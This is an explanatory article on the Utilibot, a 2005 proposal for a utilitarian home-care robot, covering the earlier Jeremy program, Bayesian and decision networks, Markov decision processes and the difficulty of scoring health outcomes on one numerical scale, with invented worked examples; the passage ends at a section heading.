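# Utilitarian Robots: The Utilibot and the Case for Machines That Maximise Human Welfare

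## What is a utilitarian robot, and why was one proposed for the home?

A utilitarian robot estimates how each available action would affect people's welfare, then takes the action with the best total. In 2005 Christopher Cloos published a design for one, the Utilibot, a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and watch over the health of the person it lived with. The idea belongs to machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science whose members try to make machines behave acceptably towards the people around them. They have argued about whether a utilitarian robot could work and whether anyone should want one.

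### The basic terms

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. If two people in a house want the television remote, a utilitarian robot gives it to whoever would gain more from having it. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson imagine the same dispute in an assisted-living home. Their robot appeals to fairness, giving the remote to one resident because the other had a turn the day before. For a utilitarian, yesterday's turn matters only if it changes how much each of them would enjoy the programme today.

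Act utilitarianism applies utilitarianism to each action rather than to general rules. A robot with the rule "always knock before entering the bathroom" would knock even after hearing someone fall. An act-utilitarian robot would work out each time whether knocking or going straight in would do more good.

A robot can't know in advance whether somebody will slip on a wet floor, so it needs a way to compare risks. One way is to calculate each action's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In a made-up example, a fall counts as −100 and a clean floor without a fall as +2. Mopping at noon, with a 10% chance of a fall, has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 2 = −8.2. Mopping at night, with a 1% chance, has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98, so the robot mops at night.

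An artificial moral agent is a machine built to let moral considerations guide its choices. A robot that puts off mopping because it has calculated that someone might get hurt qualifies, but a vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs because its maker fitted a drop sensor does not. The definition leaves open whether the machine is conscious or can sensibly be blamed.

### Gips, Jeremy and the 2005 symposium

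The question of what such a machine should be told to do is older than the Utilibot. James Gips (1991), a computer scientist at Boston College, asked in *Towards the Ethical Robot* about mobile robots that range freely, "What should their top-level instructions look like?" He first considered the best-known answer, the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey humans and the third to protect itself, so far as the earlier laws allow. Gips rejected all three as "laws for slaves". He wanted robots that behave like ethical people, and he went through the main families of ethical theory to see which of them a programmer could use.

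A person who took utilitarianism seriously would have to ask before every restaurant meal whether the money would do more good feeding starving children, and hardly anyone lives like that. Gips thought a robot could, which made the theory attractive. A government or a rich philanthropist might build thousands of such moral saints and send them out to help people, though he asked in a parenthesis whether we would like the consequences. He called consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, the most "scientific" at first glance, but he saw no good way to predict one person's happiness in units that could be added to another's. Theories built on rules, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten ("Don't kill", "Keep your promise"), looked more promising to him as a basis for a program, although he had no easy answer for cases where the rules conflict.

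The first program to do the utilitarian sum got round the problem of units by fixing them in advance. The Andersons and Chris Armen, a computer scientist at Amherst College, wrote it in 2004 and called it Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who described ethics as "moral arithmetic". It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version in which welfare means pleasure minus displeasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it worked. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks a rough estimate of how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. Jeremy turns the words into numbers. "Very pleasurable" becomes 2, "somewhat pleasurable" 1, neither 0, "somewhat displeasurable" −1 and "very displeasurable" −2; "very likely" becomes 0.8, "somewhat likely" 0.5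 and "not very likely" 0.2. For each action the program then computes

net pleasure = Σ (pleasure × likelihood), summed over everyone affected,

and it displays the action with the highest result, or several actions if they tie.

In an invented case, Ann wants the floor vacuumed while Ben is asleep in the next room. The choice is between vacuuming now and waiting until this afternoon.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Net pleasure |
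|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | very pleasurable, very likely: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | very displeasurable, somewhat likely: −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Vacuum this afternoon | somewhat pleasurable, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | neither: 0 | 0.8 |

Jeremy recommends the afternoon. But if the user thinks Ben sleeps soundly and changes "somewhat likely" to "not very likely", Ben's entry for vacuuming now shrinks to −0.4, the total rises to 1.2, and Jeremy recommends vacuuming now instead. The arithmetic is simple, and the result depends on the user's estimates. The program also treats Ann's "very pleasurable" as equal in size to Ben's "very displeasurable", which is the assumption Gips had doubted.

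Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, because it would calculate strictly, favour nobody and could consider every option. The machine would need the same data as a person, which Jeremy got from someone at a keyboard. They also no longer considered the theory a complete guide. They noted that most ethicists think it can permit killing one person to save five, and by 2006 they were working on a program that balances several duties.

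Cloos's paper on the Utilibot appeared at a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, chaired by the Andersons and Armen. The symposium was one of eight in the autumn series that AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held from 4 to 6 November 2005. The contents list also includes papers on Asimov's laws, the moral status of robots and what statistics could do for ethics (AAAI, 2005). Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, counted only three presentations that had to do with implementation and called them "pretty primitive". He goes on to describe an adviser on medical ethics and two programs that compare or look up past cases, but not the Utilibot.

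In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) says that he "sketches a potential implementation", and he reports no robot, software or trial. The paper gives little other information about him. Its title block lists a postal address in Stockton, California, and a personal email account, but no university or company.

### Why the home?

Cloos's first reason was that robots were already entering homes. He writes that people had bought 1.2 million service robots for domestic use as of 2003, and cites a United Nations survey projecting 6.6 million by 2007. Press accounts of that survey give lower numbers. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) reports about 610,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers in operation at the end of 2003, with more than 4 million more projected between 2004 and 2007. CBS News' *U.N. Predicts Boom In Robot Labor* gives nearly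 the same totals. Perhaps Cloos's figure includes other machines, such as toys, but he offers no breakdown. Both sets of figures show steep growth, but they do not show that robots need ethics, since a robot lawnmower faces few moral choices. Cloos therefore adds a forecast that Sony, Honda and Mitsubishi were racing to sell a humanoid companion, and that more capable robots would have to make more decisions on their own.

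His second reason was that the home is dangerous to begin with. From Runyan and Casteel (2004), in *The State of Home Safety in America*, he takes a figure of 12 million nonfatal unintentional injuries a year in American homes, and he names falls, poisoning and fires or burns as the three main causes of the fatal ones. The researchers' own university was more specific: according to UNC_PLACEHOLDER

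*Injury toll in U.S. homes tops 12 million* (UNC School of Public Health, 2005) reports more than 12 million home injuries that needed medical attention in 1998, and an average of about 18,000 deaths a year between 1992 and 1999. Cloos uses the injury figure to argue that a robot that cooks and cleans will handle the same stoves, wet floors and chemicals that hurt people now, and that a robot that understood those hazards might prevent some of the injuries.

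Cloos distinguishes an autonomous robot from an appliance by its ability to adapt to its surroundings and learn new tasks. Some of its behaviour will therefore depend on how it interacts with the house, and nobody could predict that behaviour by reading the program. The house adds to the difficulty because a robot's sensors miss much of what matters, conditions change while it works, one choice affects later ones, and several people may be present. Researchers had given one robot a simulated "anger" that prompted it to warn people off, and others were building robots that learn by imitation. Cloos argues that a robot with both features might learn to threaten people in a household where they abuse it, though this is a conjecture and he cites no case of it.

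His last reason comes from Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist. Cloos reports that Brooks conceded in a 2002 book that robots cannot obey Asimov's laws, because their builders cannot make them perceptive enough to recognise "injury" or "harm" in real situations. A robot could have the First Law stored in its memory and still fail to recognise that it applies to an old man in socks on a wet floor.

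### Safety through morality

Cloos took two lessons from Brooks's remark. The first was that a robot must weigh concrete, measurable things, so he replaced "harm" with changes in pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. The second drew on Brooks's work in the 1980s, which had shown that a robot made of many simple controllers, each reacting directly to its sensors, could behave as if it were intelligent without any central reasoning. Cloos proposed that a robot might similarly begin to act ethically even if it cannot perceive ethical principles. He called this application of ethics to robots "safety through morality".

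The parallel is looser than he makes it sound. Brooks got his results by leaving deliberation out, whereas the Utilibot is built around a deliberating planner, the Wellnet. The two approaches share only the idea that good behaviour is possible without full understanding.

The phrase also marks a contrast with ordinary safety engineering. Cloos's example is the Care-O-bot, a German-built home assistant for elderly and disabled people, whose designers duplicated sensors, analysed the consequences of each system failure, and limited movement during certain actions. He calls this "hard coding" safety and doubts that it will last as robots gain autonomy, since designers cannot foresee every situation. He argues that a robot able to judge which action best protects the person could also handle unforeseen situations. Much depends on how good that judgement is, because a robot that misreads the scene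 will base its calculation on the mistake and fail to protect the person, even where a limit on arm speed would have worked. A designer could use both methods, though Cloos does not discuss this.

He then distinguishes two attitudes among robot builders. The laissez-faire view is that robots pose no threat and any safety problems will resolve themselves as the technology develops. His own, proactive view is that moral behaviour, like any other capacity, will appear in robots only if people work on it. The sooner philosophers and engineers start, he argues, the more accidents they will prevent and the more readily the public will accept robots at home. His evidence that anyone held the laissez-faire view is weak. He quotes a line from the standard AI textbook of the time, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, to the effect that machines need not be aggressive unless people build them that way,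 which is a weaker claim than saying they are safe. The Care-O-bot's designers fit neither description, because they took safety seriously but made no use of ethical theory.

Cloos explains his choice of utilitarianism only briefly, saying that its quantities suit a machine. He also responds to two standard objections, that nobody can know which action will actually turn out best and that nobody could compute all the consequences for everyone for all time. He replies that both treat utilitarianism as a procedure for making decisions, when it is a criterion for what makes an action right. An agent may decide by some other method, and his robot would use expected utility. This answers the first objection but does less for the second, because expected utilities also have to be computed, and Cloos concedes that there are too many possible emergencies and injuries for any first robot to cover.

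So he planned to start small and build the robot in three versions, the first of which takes up most of the paper. Utilibot 1.0 would look after one person in a laboratory fitted out as a home and full of sensors, and would attend only to physical health and injury. Utilibot 2.0 would add pleasure and pain, allow for faulty sensors, and offer advice on things like exercise. Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something close to happiness and, since happiness depends so much on other people, would bring a second person into the calculation. The first two versions would maximise only their user's welfare, leaving out any neighbour, visitor or spouse, so the question of counting people equally would not arise until the third.

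## How would the Utilibot have decided what to do?

The Utilibot would have chosen its actions with a program that Cloos named the Wellnet, short for "well-being software network". The program has four modules, which together are meant to find the action with the highest expected utility. The User Network estimates the user's health, and the Environment Network estimates the hazards in the house. The Decision Network adds the robot's possible actions and assigns values to their outcomes, and the Wellnet Planner makes a plan that covers many steps.

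### The chores and the emergencies

Version 1.0 would do three chores, each with a risk linked to one of the three main causes of fatal accidents at home. Mopping makes floors slippery, making tea involves a hot stove, and cleaning the kitchen counter involves a spray that can poison food. The robot would mop when the user was least likely to walk through, judging by foot traffic, past habits and the user's electronic calendar. If it still couldn't tell, it could ask, "will you be going in the kitchen area within the next twenty minutes?" After making tea, it would check for leaking gas and burners left on.

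While it worked, the robot would watch for heart attack, stroke and arrhythmia (a disorder of the heart's rhythm). It would respond by calling the emergency services, giving the user a chewable aspirin, supplying oxygen through a mask and sending the user's readings to the dispatcher or hospital. Cloos calls these actions "non-threatening", though aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

The readings would come from a CPOD, a wearable monitor developed by NASA that transmits blood pressure, temperature, breathing, blood oxygen and an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The robot would also carry an oxygen tank, a scanner to identify household products and detectors for gases such as carbon monoxide. He names the Scooba, a floor-washing robot made by iRobot, as the mop. He assumes that the Utilibot can already move around, handle objects, work out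 where it is and keep track of a person, citing other researchers' work for each ability.

### The User Network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether the user is having a stroke, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of that node's values for every combination of its causes. In Cloos's main example, risk factors such as hypertension (chronic high blood pressure) point to stroke, and stroke points to signs such as numbness and a changed ECG. The notation P(Stroke | Hypertension) means the probability of a stroke given that the person has hypertension.

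He would fill in the tables with the help of medical experts, case studies and statistical reports, then adjust them to the user. The user would complete a questionnaire on medical history, family history, medications and habits such as smoking. A short period of monitoring would then set a baseline, so that the robot could tell a worrying reading from one that was normal for that user.

Some rows of the tables would be hard to fill. If stroke has four possible causes, each present or absent, its table needs 16 rows, but Cloos quotes statistics for one cause at a time. He says that hypertension raises the risk of stroke fourfold and that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises it about fivefold. A person with both might have twenty times the usual risk if the two factors multiply, or much less if they overlap. The designers would have to find data on people with both conditions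 or ask an expert to guess.

An ordinary Bayesian network describes a single moment. Health changes from minute to minute, so the User Network is a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the diagram for each moment and links each copy, or time slice, to the next. *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time* (Russell and Norvig, 2002), a draft chapter for the textbook that Cloos follows, explains that the designer must supply starting probabilities, a transition model and a sensor model. The transition model describes how the state tends to change between slices, and the sensor model describes what readings each state tends to produce. The program repeatedly uses the transition model to predict the next state and corrects the prediction when new readings arrive.

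Suppose, with invented figures, that the time slices are a minute apart and the robot starts with a 1% probability that the user is having a stroke. A certain ECG change appears in 40% of strokes and in 2% of minutes without one. In 1,000 such cases, 10 people would be having a stroke and 4 of them would show the change, as would about 20 of the other 990. Seeing the change therefore raises the probability of a stroke to 4 ÷ (4 + 19.8), or about 17%.

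A minute later the user complains of numbness, which in this example accompanies half of all strokes and occurs in 3% of other minutes. In the transition model, a stroke in progress continues, and a new one begins with a probability of 0.001, so the estimated probability of a stroke before the complaint is still about 17%. The numbness raises it to 77%. Either sign alone would have left it below 20%.

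With many linked variables, this exact calculation soon becomes too slow, and Cloos chose an approximate method called particle filtering. It replaces each probability with a large set of guesses, or particles, each of which represents one possible state of the user. Russell and Norvig describe a cycle that the program repeats at every time step:

1. Move each particle forward one time step according to the transition model. A particle without a stroke has a small chance of acquiring one.
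2. Weight each particle by how well it fits the new reading. In the example, a particle with a stroke gets a weight of 0.4 when the ECG changes, and one without gets 0.02.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with high weights.

If 10 of 1,000 particles represent a stroke after the first step, their combined weight is 4 and the combined weight of the other 990 is 19.8. About 168 of the next 1,000 particles will then represent a stroke, which matches the 17% from the exact calculation.

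Cloos counts it as a benefit that the method "returns consistent probabilities". Russell and Norvig call a method consistent if its answers approach the correct ones, according to the tables, as the number of particles grows without limit. But a small set of particles can miss a rare event. With 100 particles and a 1% probability of stroke, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that no particle has a stroke, and the program would then treat the ECG change as harmless.

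Sensors can also fail. Russell and Norvig imagine a robot whose battery meter shows a full charge twenty times in a row and then drops to zero. If the sensor model allows only for small errors, two zeros are enough for the robot to conclude that the battery is flat. Allowing for a 3% chance of a nonsense reading lets it ignore a brief fault, but after five zeros it reaches the same wrong conclusion. Adding a node for whether the meter is broken lets the program compare the probabilities of a broken meter and a flat battery. On the Utilibot, a loose electrode on the user's chest could look like a stopped heart. Cloos leaves sensor error to version 2.0, although a dynamic Bayesian network could represent it from the start.

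He proposed to test the User Network in the laboratory by sending the robot simulated ECG readings while the user acted out the symptoms of a stroke. This would show whether the program recognises the pattern its designers expected, but not whether it recognises a real stroke at home, which may look different.

An earlier care robot had used a similar model. In a footnote, Cloos mentions a machine that helped elderly people with their daily activities in a nursing home and represented its users with a variant of a Bayesian network. He doesn't claim that it diagnosed strokes.

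### The Environment Network

The Environment Network applies the same methods to the house. Its tables hold probabilities such as P(Fall | WetFloor) and P(Poisoning | CarbonMonoxide), and its database covers cleaning products, medicines, gases, sharp objects and appliances. The program uses these to map where the hazards are and how likely an injury is in each place. For example, P(Fall | Kitchen, WetFloor = true) is the probability of a fall in the kitchen when its floor is wet. Each place needs its own figure because a wet tiled kitchen is probably more dangerous than a damp carpet in the hall.

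To test this module, Cloos would bring new hazards into the house and see whether the robot recognised them and updated the map. If somebody put a bottle of drain cleaner under the sink, for example, the robot would scan the label, look up the product in its toxicology database and mark the cupboard as dangerous. The database could list the effects of swallowing drain cleaner, but not the probability that this user would swallow any, which depends on the user's eyesight and memory and on whether the bottle is kept near drinks. Cloos does not say where that probability would come from.

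To decide when to mop, the robot would need to estimate the chance that the user will walk on the wet floor and the chance that a person who does will fall. The chance of falling depends mostly on the floor, but whether the user will walk on it depends on their plans, so the robot would consult the calendar or ask.

### The Decision Network

A decision network is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for the available actions and the utility of the possible outcomes. For each action, a program calculates how likely each outcome would be, then compares the actions' expected utilities. Medical decisions fit this form too, and Cloos cites earlier work that used such a network to compare treatments for a narrowing of the aorta, the body's main artery.

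The Utilibot would use a dynamic decision network, which adds time slices to an ordinary decision network. *Dynamic Decision Networks*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates the idea with a robot that delivers coffee. Whether the robot has coffee at the next moment depends on whether it has coffee now, where it is and what it does. The probabilities can allow for the robot dropping the cup, or for somebody unexpectedly handing it another.

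Cloos's Decision Network combines the outputs of the User Network and the Environment Network with information about the robot's position and condition. It then selects suitable actions from a library of chores called the Task Network. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. In the tea-making chore, for example, the action HeatWater has water and a hot stove as its preconditions and hot water as its effect.

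That entry contains only the intended effect. The stove is still on after the water has boiled, and the robot will take this into account only if the designers have also linked a burner left on to burns and fires, as Cloos says they must. They would have to do the same for every side effect of every chore, and a missing link would make a dangerous action look harmless to the robot.

The network also needs a utility for each outcome. Version 1.0 scores improvements in health as positive and deteriorations as negative, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for the best possible vital signs, though a single scale may not capture everything that matters.

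The mopping decision shows how the parts fit together. The probabilities and the value of a fall are invented. If the robot mops now, there is a 0.3 chance that the user crosses the wet floor. If it asks the user and waits for a better moment, the chance drops to 0.02. A user who crosses has a 0.05 chance of falling. A fall is worth −600, and no harm is worth +1000.

| Action | Chance of a fall | Expected utility |
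|---|---|---|
| Mop now | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.015 × (−600) + 0.985 × 1000 = 976 |
| Ask, then wait | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.001 × (−600) + 0.999 × 1000 = 998.4 |

The robot asks and waits. Both results follow from a shorter formula, 1000 − 1600 × (chance of crossing) × (chance of falling), where 1600 is the difference in points between a fall and no harm. Waiting is better by 22.4 points because it cuts the chance of crossing by 0.28. If the user were young and wore rubber soles, so that the chance of falling was 0.005, the advantage would shrink to 2.24 points, and even a small reason to hurry could outweigh it.

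The calculation leaves out a third option, never mopping. Because the floor would stay dry, that option would score the full 1000 and beat the other two. A clean floor has almost no effect on a person's pulse or blood pressure, so a robot that chose actions only by their effect on vital signs would have little reason to do housework. In Cloos's scheme, the Planner's reward function provides that reason.

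### The Wellnet Planner

A decision network on its own is best suited to single choices, but in a house one choice often affects the next. Lighting the stove is a good idea only if the robot will still be there to turn it off, and starting on the counter may leave the robot far from the phone. Cloos therefore adds the Planner, which treats the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP).

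An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, such as "floor dirty, user nearby", with one of them as the starting point;
- the actions available in each state;
- a transition model T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s), a number for being in state s.

It also assumes that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one. If a user who tripped yesterday is more likely to trip today, the state has to record the earlier trip.

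The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. A fixed list of instructions wouldn't be enough, because the user may walk in halfway through, and the robot then needs an action for a wet floor with a person on it. Once the program has worked out the policy, the robot only has to identify its state and look up the action. This suits the two-layer design Cloos had in mind, in which a slow layer plans and a fast one reacts. He describes only the planning layer and leaves the fast layer and the robot's ability to learn for later work.

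In a footnote he distinguishes the reward R(s), which is the short-term value of being in a state, from the utility U(s), which is the long-term value and takes into account all the states likely to follow. A kitchen with a lit stove might have a slightly negative reward because the flame is a hazard, but a high utility because the user is about to get a cup of tea. A bowl of fruit just sprayed with cleaner may harm nobody for hours, but its utility is low because somebody will probably eat the fruit.

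The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects the two:

U(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ T(s, a, s′) U(s′)

For each action, the equation multiplies the utility of each possible next state s′ by the probability of reaching it and adds up the results. "Max" selects the action with the highest total. The equation then multiplies that total by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and adds the reward for the present state. Because the utility of one state depends on the utilities of others, the program has to solve the equations for all the states together.

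Cloos does not print the equation or choose a value for γ, but the value would matter. Suppose that each step lasts a minute and γ is 0.99. Harm an hour away would count for about 55% of its full value, and harm a day away for less than a millionth. This robot would give almost no weight to poisoning the fruit that the user was going to eat tomorrow.

Cloos uses policy iteration to solve the MDP. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter from a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, describes its two steps. In policy evaluation, the program calculates the utility of each state if the robot follows a given policy. In policy improvement, it uses those utilities to check whether a different action would be better in any state, and changes the policy wherever one would. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. This must happen eventually, because an MDP with a finite number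 of states has a finite number of policies, and each round finds a better one until none remains. The process can start from any policy, though the *Policy Iteration* page of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that a good approximation of the optimal policy works best.

A small version of the mopping problem illustrates the method, again with invented figures. The floor is dirty, and the user is either nearby or away. Mopping leads to either no harm or a fall. With the values and probabilities used earlier, it is worth 976 when the user is nearby and 998.4 when the user is away. If the robot waits, a nearby user has a 0.5 chance of leaving, and an absent user has a 0.2 chance of coming back. Each step with a dirty floor has a reward of −5, and γ is 1. The program starts with the policy "always mop".

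| Round | User is | Current policy | U(s) under that policy | Value of mopping | Value of waiting | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearby | mop | 971 | 976 | 982.2 | wait |
| 1 | away | mop | 993.4 | 998.4 | 988.9 | mop |
| 2 | nearby | wait | 983.4 | 976 | 988.4 | wait |
| 2 | away | mop | 993.4 | 998.4 | 991.4 | mop |

In the first round, the utility with the user nearby is 976 − 5 = 971, and with the user away it is 998.4 − 5 = 993.4. Waiting while the user is nearby leads to either state with equal probability, so it is worth their average, 982.2. That is more than 976, so the program changes the policy. It then recalculates the utilities and finds no further improvement, so the robot waits while the user is nearby and mops once the user has left.

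The result depends on the −5 penalty for a dirty floor. If the penalty were larger than 11.2 points per step, the optimal policy would be to mop immediately, even with the user nearby. Cloos says that an MDP can resolve conflicts between speed and safety, and that the designer does this by specifying the rewards. The algorithm finds the best policy for a given penalty, but the designer sets the penalty by judging how much risk of a fall a clean floor is worth.

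Cloos's way of combining the two modules also has a problem. He writes that rewards and utilities "can both be assigned to states". In the standard method, the designer chooses the rewards, the transition model and γ, and the Bellman equations then have exactly one solution for U(s). Utilities set by hand as well would probably contradict that solution. The simplest fix is to treat the health values from the Decision Network as the rewards for final outcomes, as in the example above.

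In his kitchen counter example, he gives the robot a negative reward for spraying cleaner while there is food on the counter. He says that in training the robot must link this reward to the harm that might follow when somebody eats the food. The immediate penalty lets the robot avoid the mistake without predicting whether anyone will eat the food. But if the model also includes the later poisoning, it counts the same harm twice, and the robot may become more cautious around food than the danger justifies.

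### Rewards in an emergency

The designer's influence on the robot's decisions is clearest in an emergency. If the user is having a stroke, Cloos does not want the robot to take a slow, cautious route to the phone, so he gives a high positive reward for finding the phone or the user and a strongly negative reward for every other state.

*Making Complex Decisions* shows how such numbers affect an agent's choices. The agent moves around a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1, and each move has a one in five chance of slipping sideways. When the penalty for each step is 0.04, the agent takes the long way round to avoid slipping into the −1 exit. When the penalty is between about 0.09 and 0.43, the agent takes the shortcut and accepts the risk. When it is above about 1.63, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit, because staying in the grid is worse.

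The same thing would happen to the Utilibot. Suppose the direct way to the phone takes two steps across a freshly mopped floor, with a 10% chance that the robot slips and never makes the call. The dry way takes six steps and is safe. Reaching the phone is worth +1000, failing to reach it is worth −1000, and each step carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 10 points, the direct way is worth 0.9 × 1000 − 0.1 × 1000 − 20 = 780 and the dry way is worth 1000 − 60 = 940, so the robot takes the dry way. If the penalty is 100 points, the direct way is worth 600 and the dry way 400, so the robot crosses the wet floor. The two routes are equally good when the penalty is 50 points.

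A designer could derive the penalty for each step from the user's welfare by estimating how much worse a stroke becomes with each minute's delay. The robot would then hurry only as much as the delay justified. Cloos instead sets the rewards directly, so a person decides in advance how much risk the robot should take. There is a good practical reason for this, since the robot shouldn't spend time on medical forecasts while the user lies on the floor. But it makes this part of the design look rather like the "hard coding" of safety that he criticised in the Care-O-bot. The reward for finding a phone is assigned to the robot's progress, and it is only as accurate a measure of the user's welfare as the designer's guess.

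His description also leaves out some of the robot's emergency duties. If every state except finding the phone or the user has a negative reward, the robot gets no reward for giving oxygen once it has found the user. The designers would need to add rewards for the later actions and decide their order, for example whether the robot should call before helping.

All this assumes that the robot knows there is an emergency. An MDP requires the robot to know its state at every moment, which is why Cloos confined version 1.0 to a laboratory full of sensors. But no sensor can directly detect a stroke. The User Network produces only a probability, and Cloos does not say how high it must be before the Planner treats the situation as an emergency.

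With the 17% probability of a stroke from the earlier example, a robot that maximises expected utility could call for help even though "no stroke" is the most likely state. A robot that acted on the most likely state would go on mopping. Suppose that a stroke has a utility of −300 if the robot calls for help immediately and −900 if it does not, while a healthy user has a utility of 1000 without a call and 980 after a needless one. The expected utility of calling is 0.17 × (−300) + 0.83 × 980, or about 762, and that of not calling is about 677. With these invented values, the robot should call whenever the probability of a stroke is above roughly 3%.

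Questions raise the same difficulty. Asking "are you experiencing crushing chest pain?" doesn't change the user's heart, only what the robot can infer about it. In an MDP that assumes full knowledge of the user's condition, the answer has no value, so the Planner would never ask. The designers could avoid this by making the answer part of the state, but then the model would have to represent the robot's uncertainty.

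### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Cloos planned to deal with uncertainty in version 2.0 by replacing the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot would then assign a probability to each possible state and act on those probabilities, instead of assuming that it knows the true state. This would let it work in a house with fewer sensors, though POMDPs are generally much harder to solve. To measure pleasure and pain, he would use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's concept of experienced utility, along with a standard 36-question health survey. The robot would also recognise more emergencies, including choking and drowning, and it could read e-books to the user or listen while the user talked through a problem. Version 3.0 would use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to account for its second user. Cloos gives each version only a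 paragraph or two, with no equations or worked examples, and notes that most research on multiple agents concerned teams of robots, not households.

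## Can health and safety be put on one numerical scale?

The Wellnet can weigh a fall against a clean floor only if both are scored on the same scale. Cloos's scale runs from −1000 (death) to +1000 (optimal vital signs). He treats a body temperature of 108°F (42.2°C) or more as fatal and scores it −1000, while a high fever of 104°F (40°C) "may receive" −800. He argues that the scale is not arbitrary because the best value of a vital sign, such as 120/80 for blood pressure, is the same across the species. A designer can then score any reading by its distance from the best value or from the extremes.

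### What is a fever of 104°F worth?

Medical facts can settle the two ends of this scale, but not the numbers in between. The simplest rule would be a straight line from +1000 at the normal temperature of 98.6°F to −1000 at 108°F. A temperature of 104°F is 5.4 of the 9.4 degrees along that line, so it would score 1000 − (5.4 ÷ 9.4) × 2000, or about −149. Cloos gives it a far lower score, −800, without explaining why. His figures imply a loss of 1,800 points over the first 5.4 degrees and only 200 over the last 4, which makes developing a 104°F fever nine times as bad as going from that fever to death.

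The number matters because a robot that maximises expected utility will gamble on it. On these figures, a certain fever of 104°F is exactly as bad as a 90% chance of death with a 10% chance of perfect health:

0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800

A drug that killed 85% of the people who took it and cured the rest at once would have an expected utility of −700, so the robot would rather give the drug than let the fever run its course. Yet most people with such a fever recover, and hardly anyone would take the drug. The straight line is not much better, since it scores the fever at −149, the same as a 57% chance of death. If the user would accept at most a 1% risk of dying to escape the fever, the fever should score 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 1000 = 980.

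The invented −600 for a fall in the mopping example has the same fault, because it makes a fall as bad as an 80% chance of death. If a fall were only as bad as a 2% chance of death, it would score 960. Asking and waiting would then beat mopping at once by 0.56 points instead of 22.4, so almost any reason to hurry would reverse the decision.

| Outcome | Score | Equally bad chance of death |
|---|---|---|
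| 104°F, Cloos's figure | −800 | 90% |
| 104°F, straight line | −149 | 57% |
| 104°F, if the user would risk 1% to escape it | 980 | 1% |
| Fall, mopping example | −600 | 80% |
| Fall, if the user would risk 2% to escape it | 960 | 2% |

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

An ordinal scale puts outcomes in order, and a cardinal scale also measures the gaps between them. A robot that maximises expected utility needs a cardinal scale, because its choices depend on the size of the gaps. Suppose it must choose between a certain fever and a coin toss between death and perfect health. It picks the coin toss if the fever scores nearly as low as death, and the fever if it scores nearly as high as perfect health, although the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

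The units and zero point of a cardinal utility scale are arbitrary, as they are in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Cloos could have used a scale from 0 to 1 without changing any decisions, provided he converted every other number too, including the rewards for chores. Equal rises in temperature do not cause equal harm, since two extra degrees are minor at 98.6°F and serious at 105°F. Vital signs are therefore not a ready-made utility scale, though they may look like one because thermometer readings are also cardinal.

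Health economists get cardinal values from people's choices. In the standard gamble, an interviewer describes a health state and asks the person to choose between living in that state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.95, the state has a weight of 0.95 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The same state would score 2000 × 0.95 − 1000 = 900 on Cloos's scale. Another method, the time trade-off, asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state.

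Multiplying the weight by the time spent in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at a weight of 0.95 make 9.5 QALYs. Cloos's score of −800 for the fever converts to a weight of 0.1, so a person with the fever for three days loses 0.9 × 3 ÷ 365, or about 0.0074 QALYs. Somebody with ten healthy years ahead loses 10 QALYs by dying. For that person, the fever is as bad as a 1 in 1,350 chance of death, which would put it at about 998.5 on the original scale, far above Cloos's −800.

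The Planner would need some way to account for how long a condition lasts. If the robot lost 800 points for each minute of fever and 1000 points once for a death, two minutes of fever would score worse than dying. If the fever instead counted only once, as a final outcome, an hour-long fever would score the same as a month-long one.

QALYs still involve judgement. They replace a designer's guess with the choices of the people surveyed, and those choices depend on the survey method and on who answers. People who dread any risk of death will give health states high weights in a standard gamble, and people who live with a disability often rate it less badly than people who only imagine it. For a robot with a single user, the user is the obvious person to ask, but Cloos's starting questionnaire has no questions about which risks the user would run to avoid which conditions.

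### Several conditions at once

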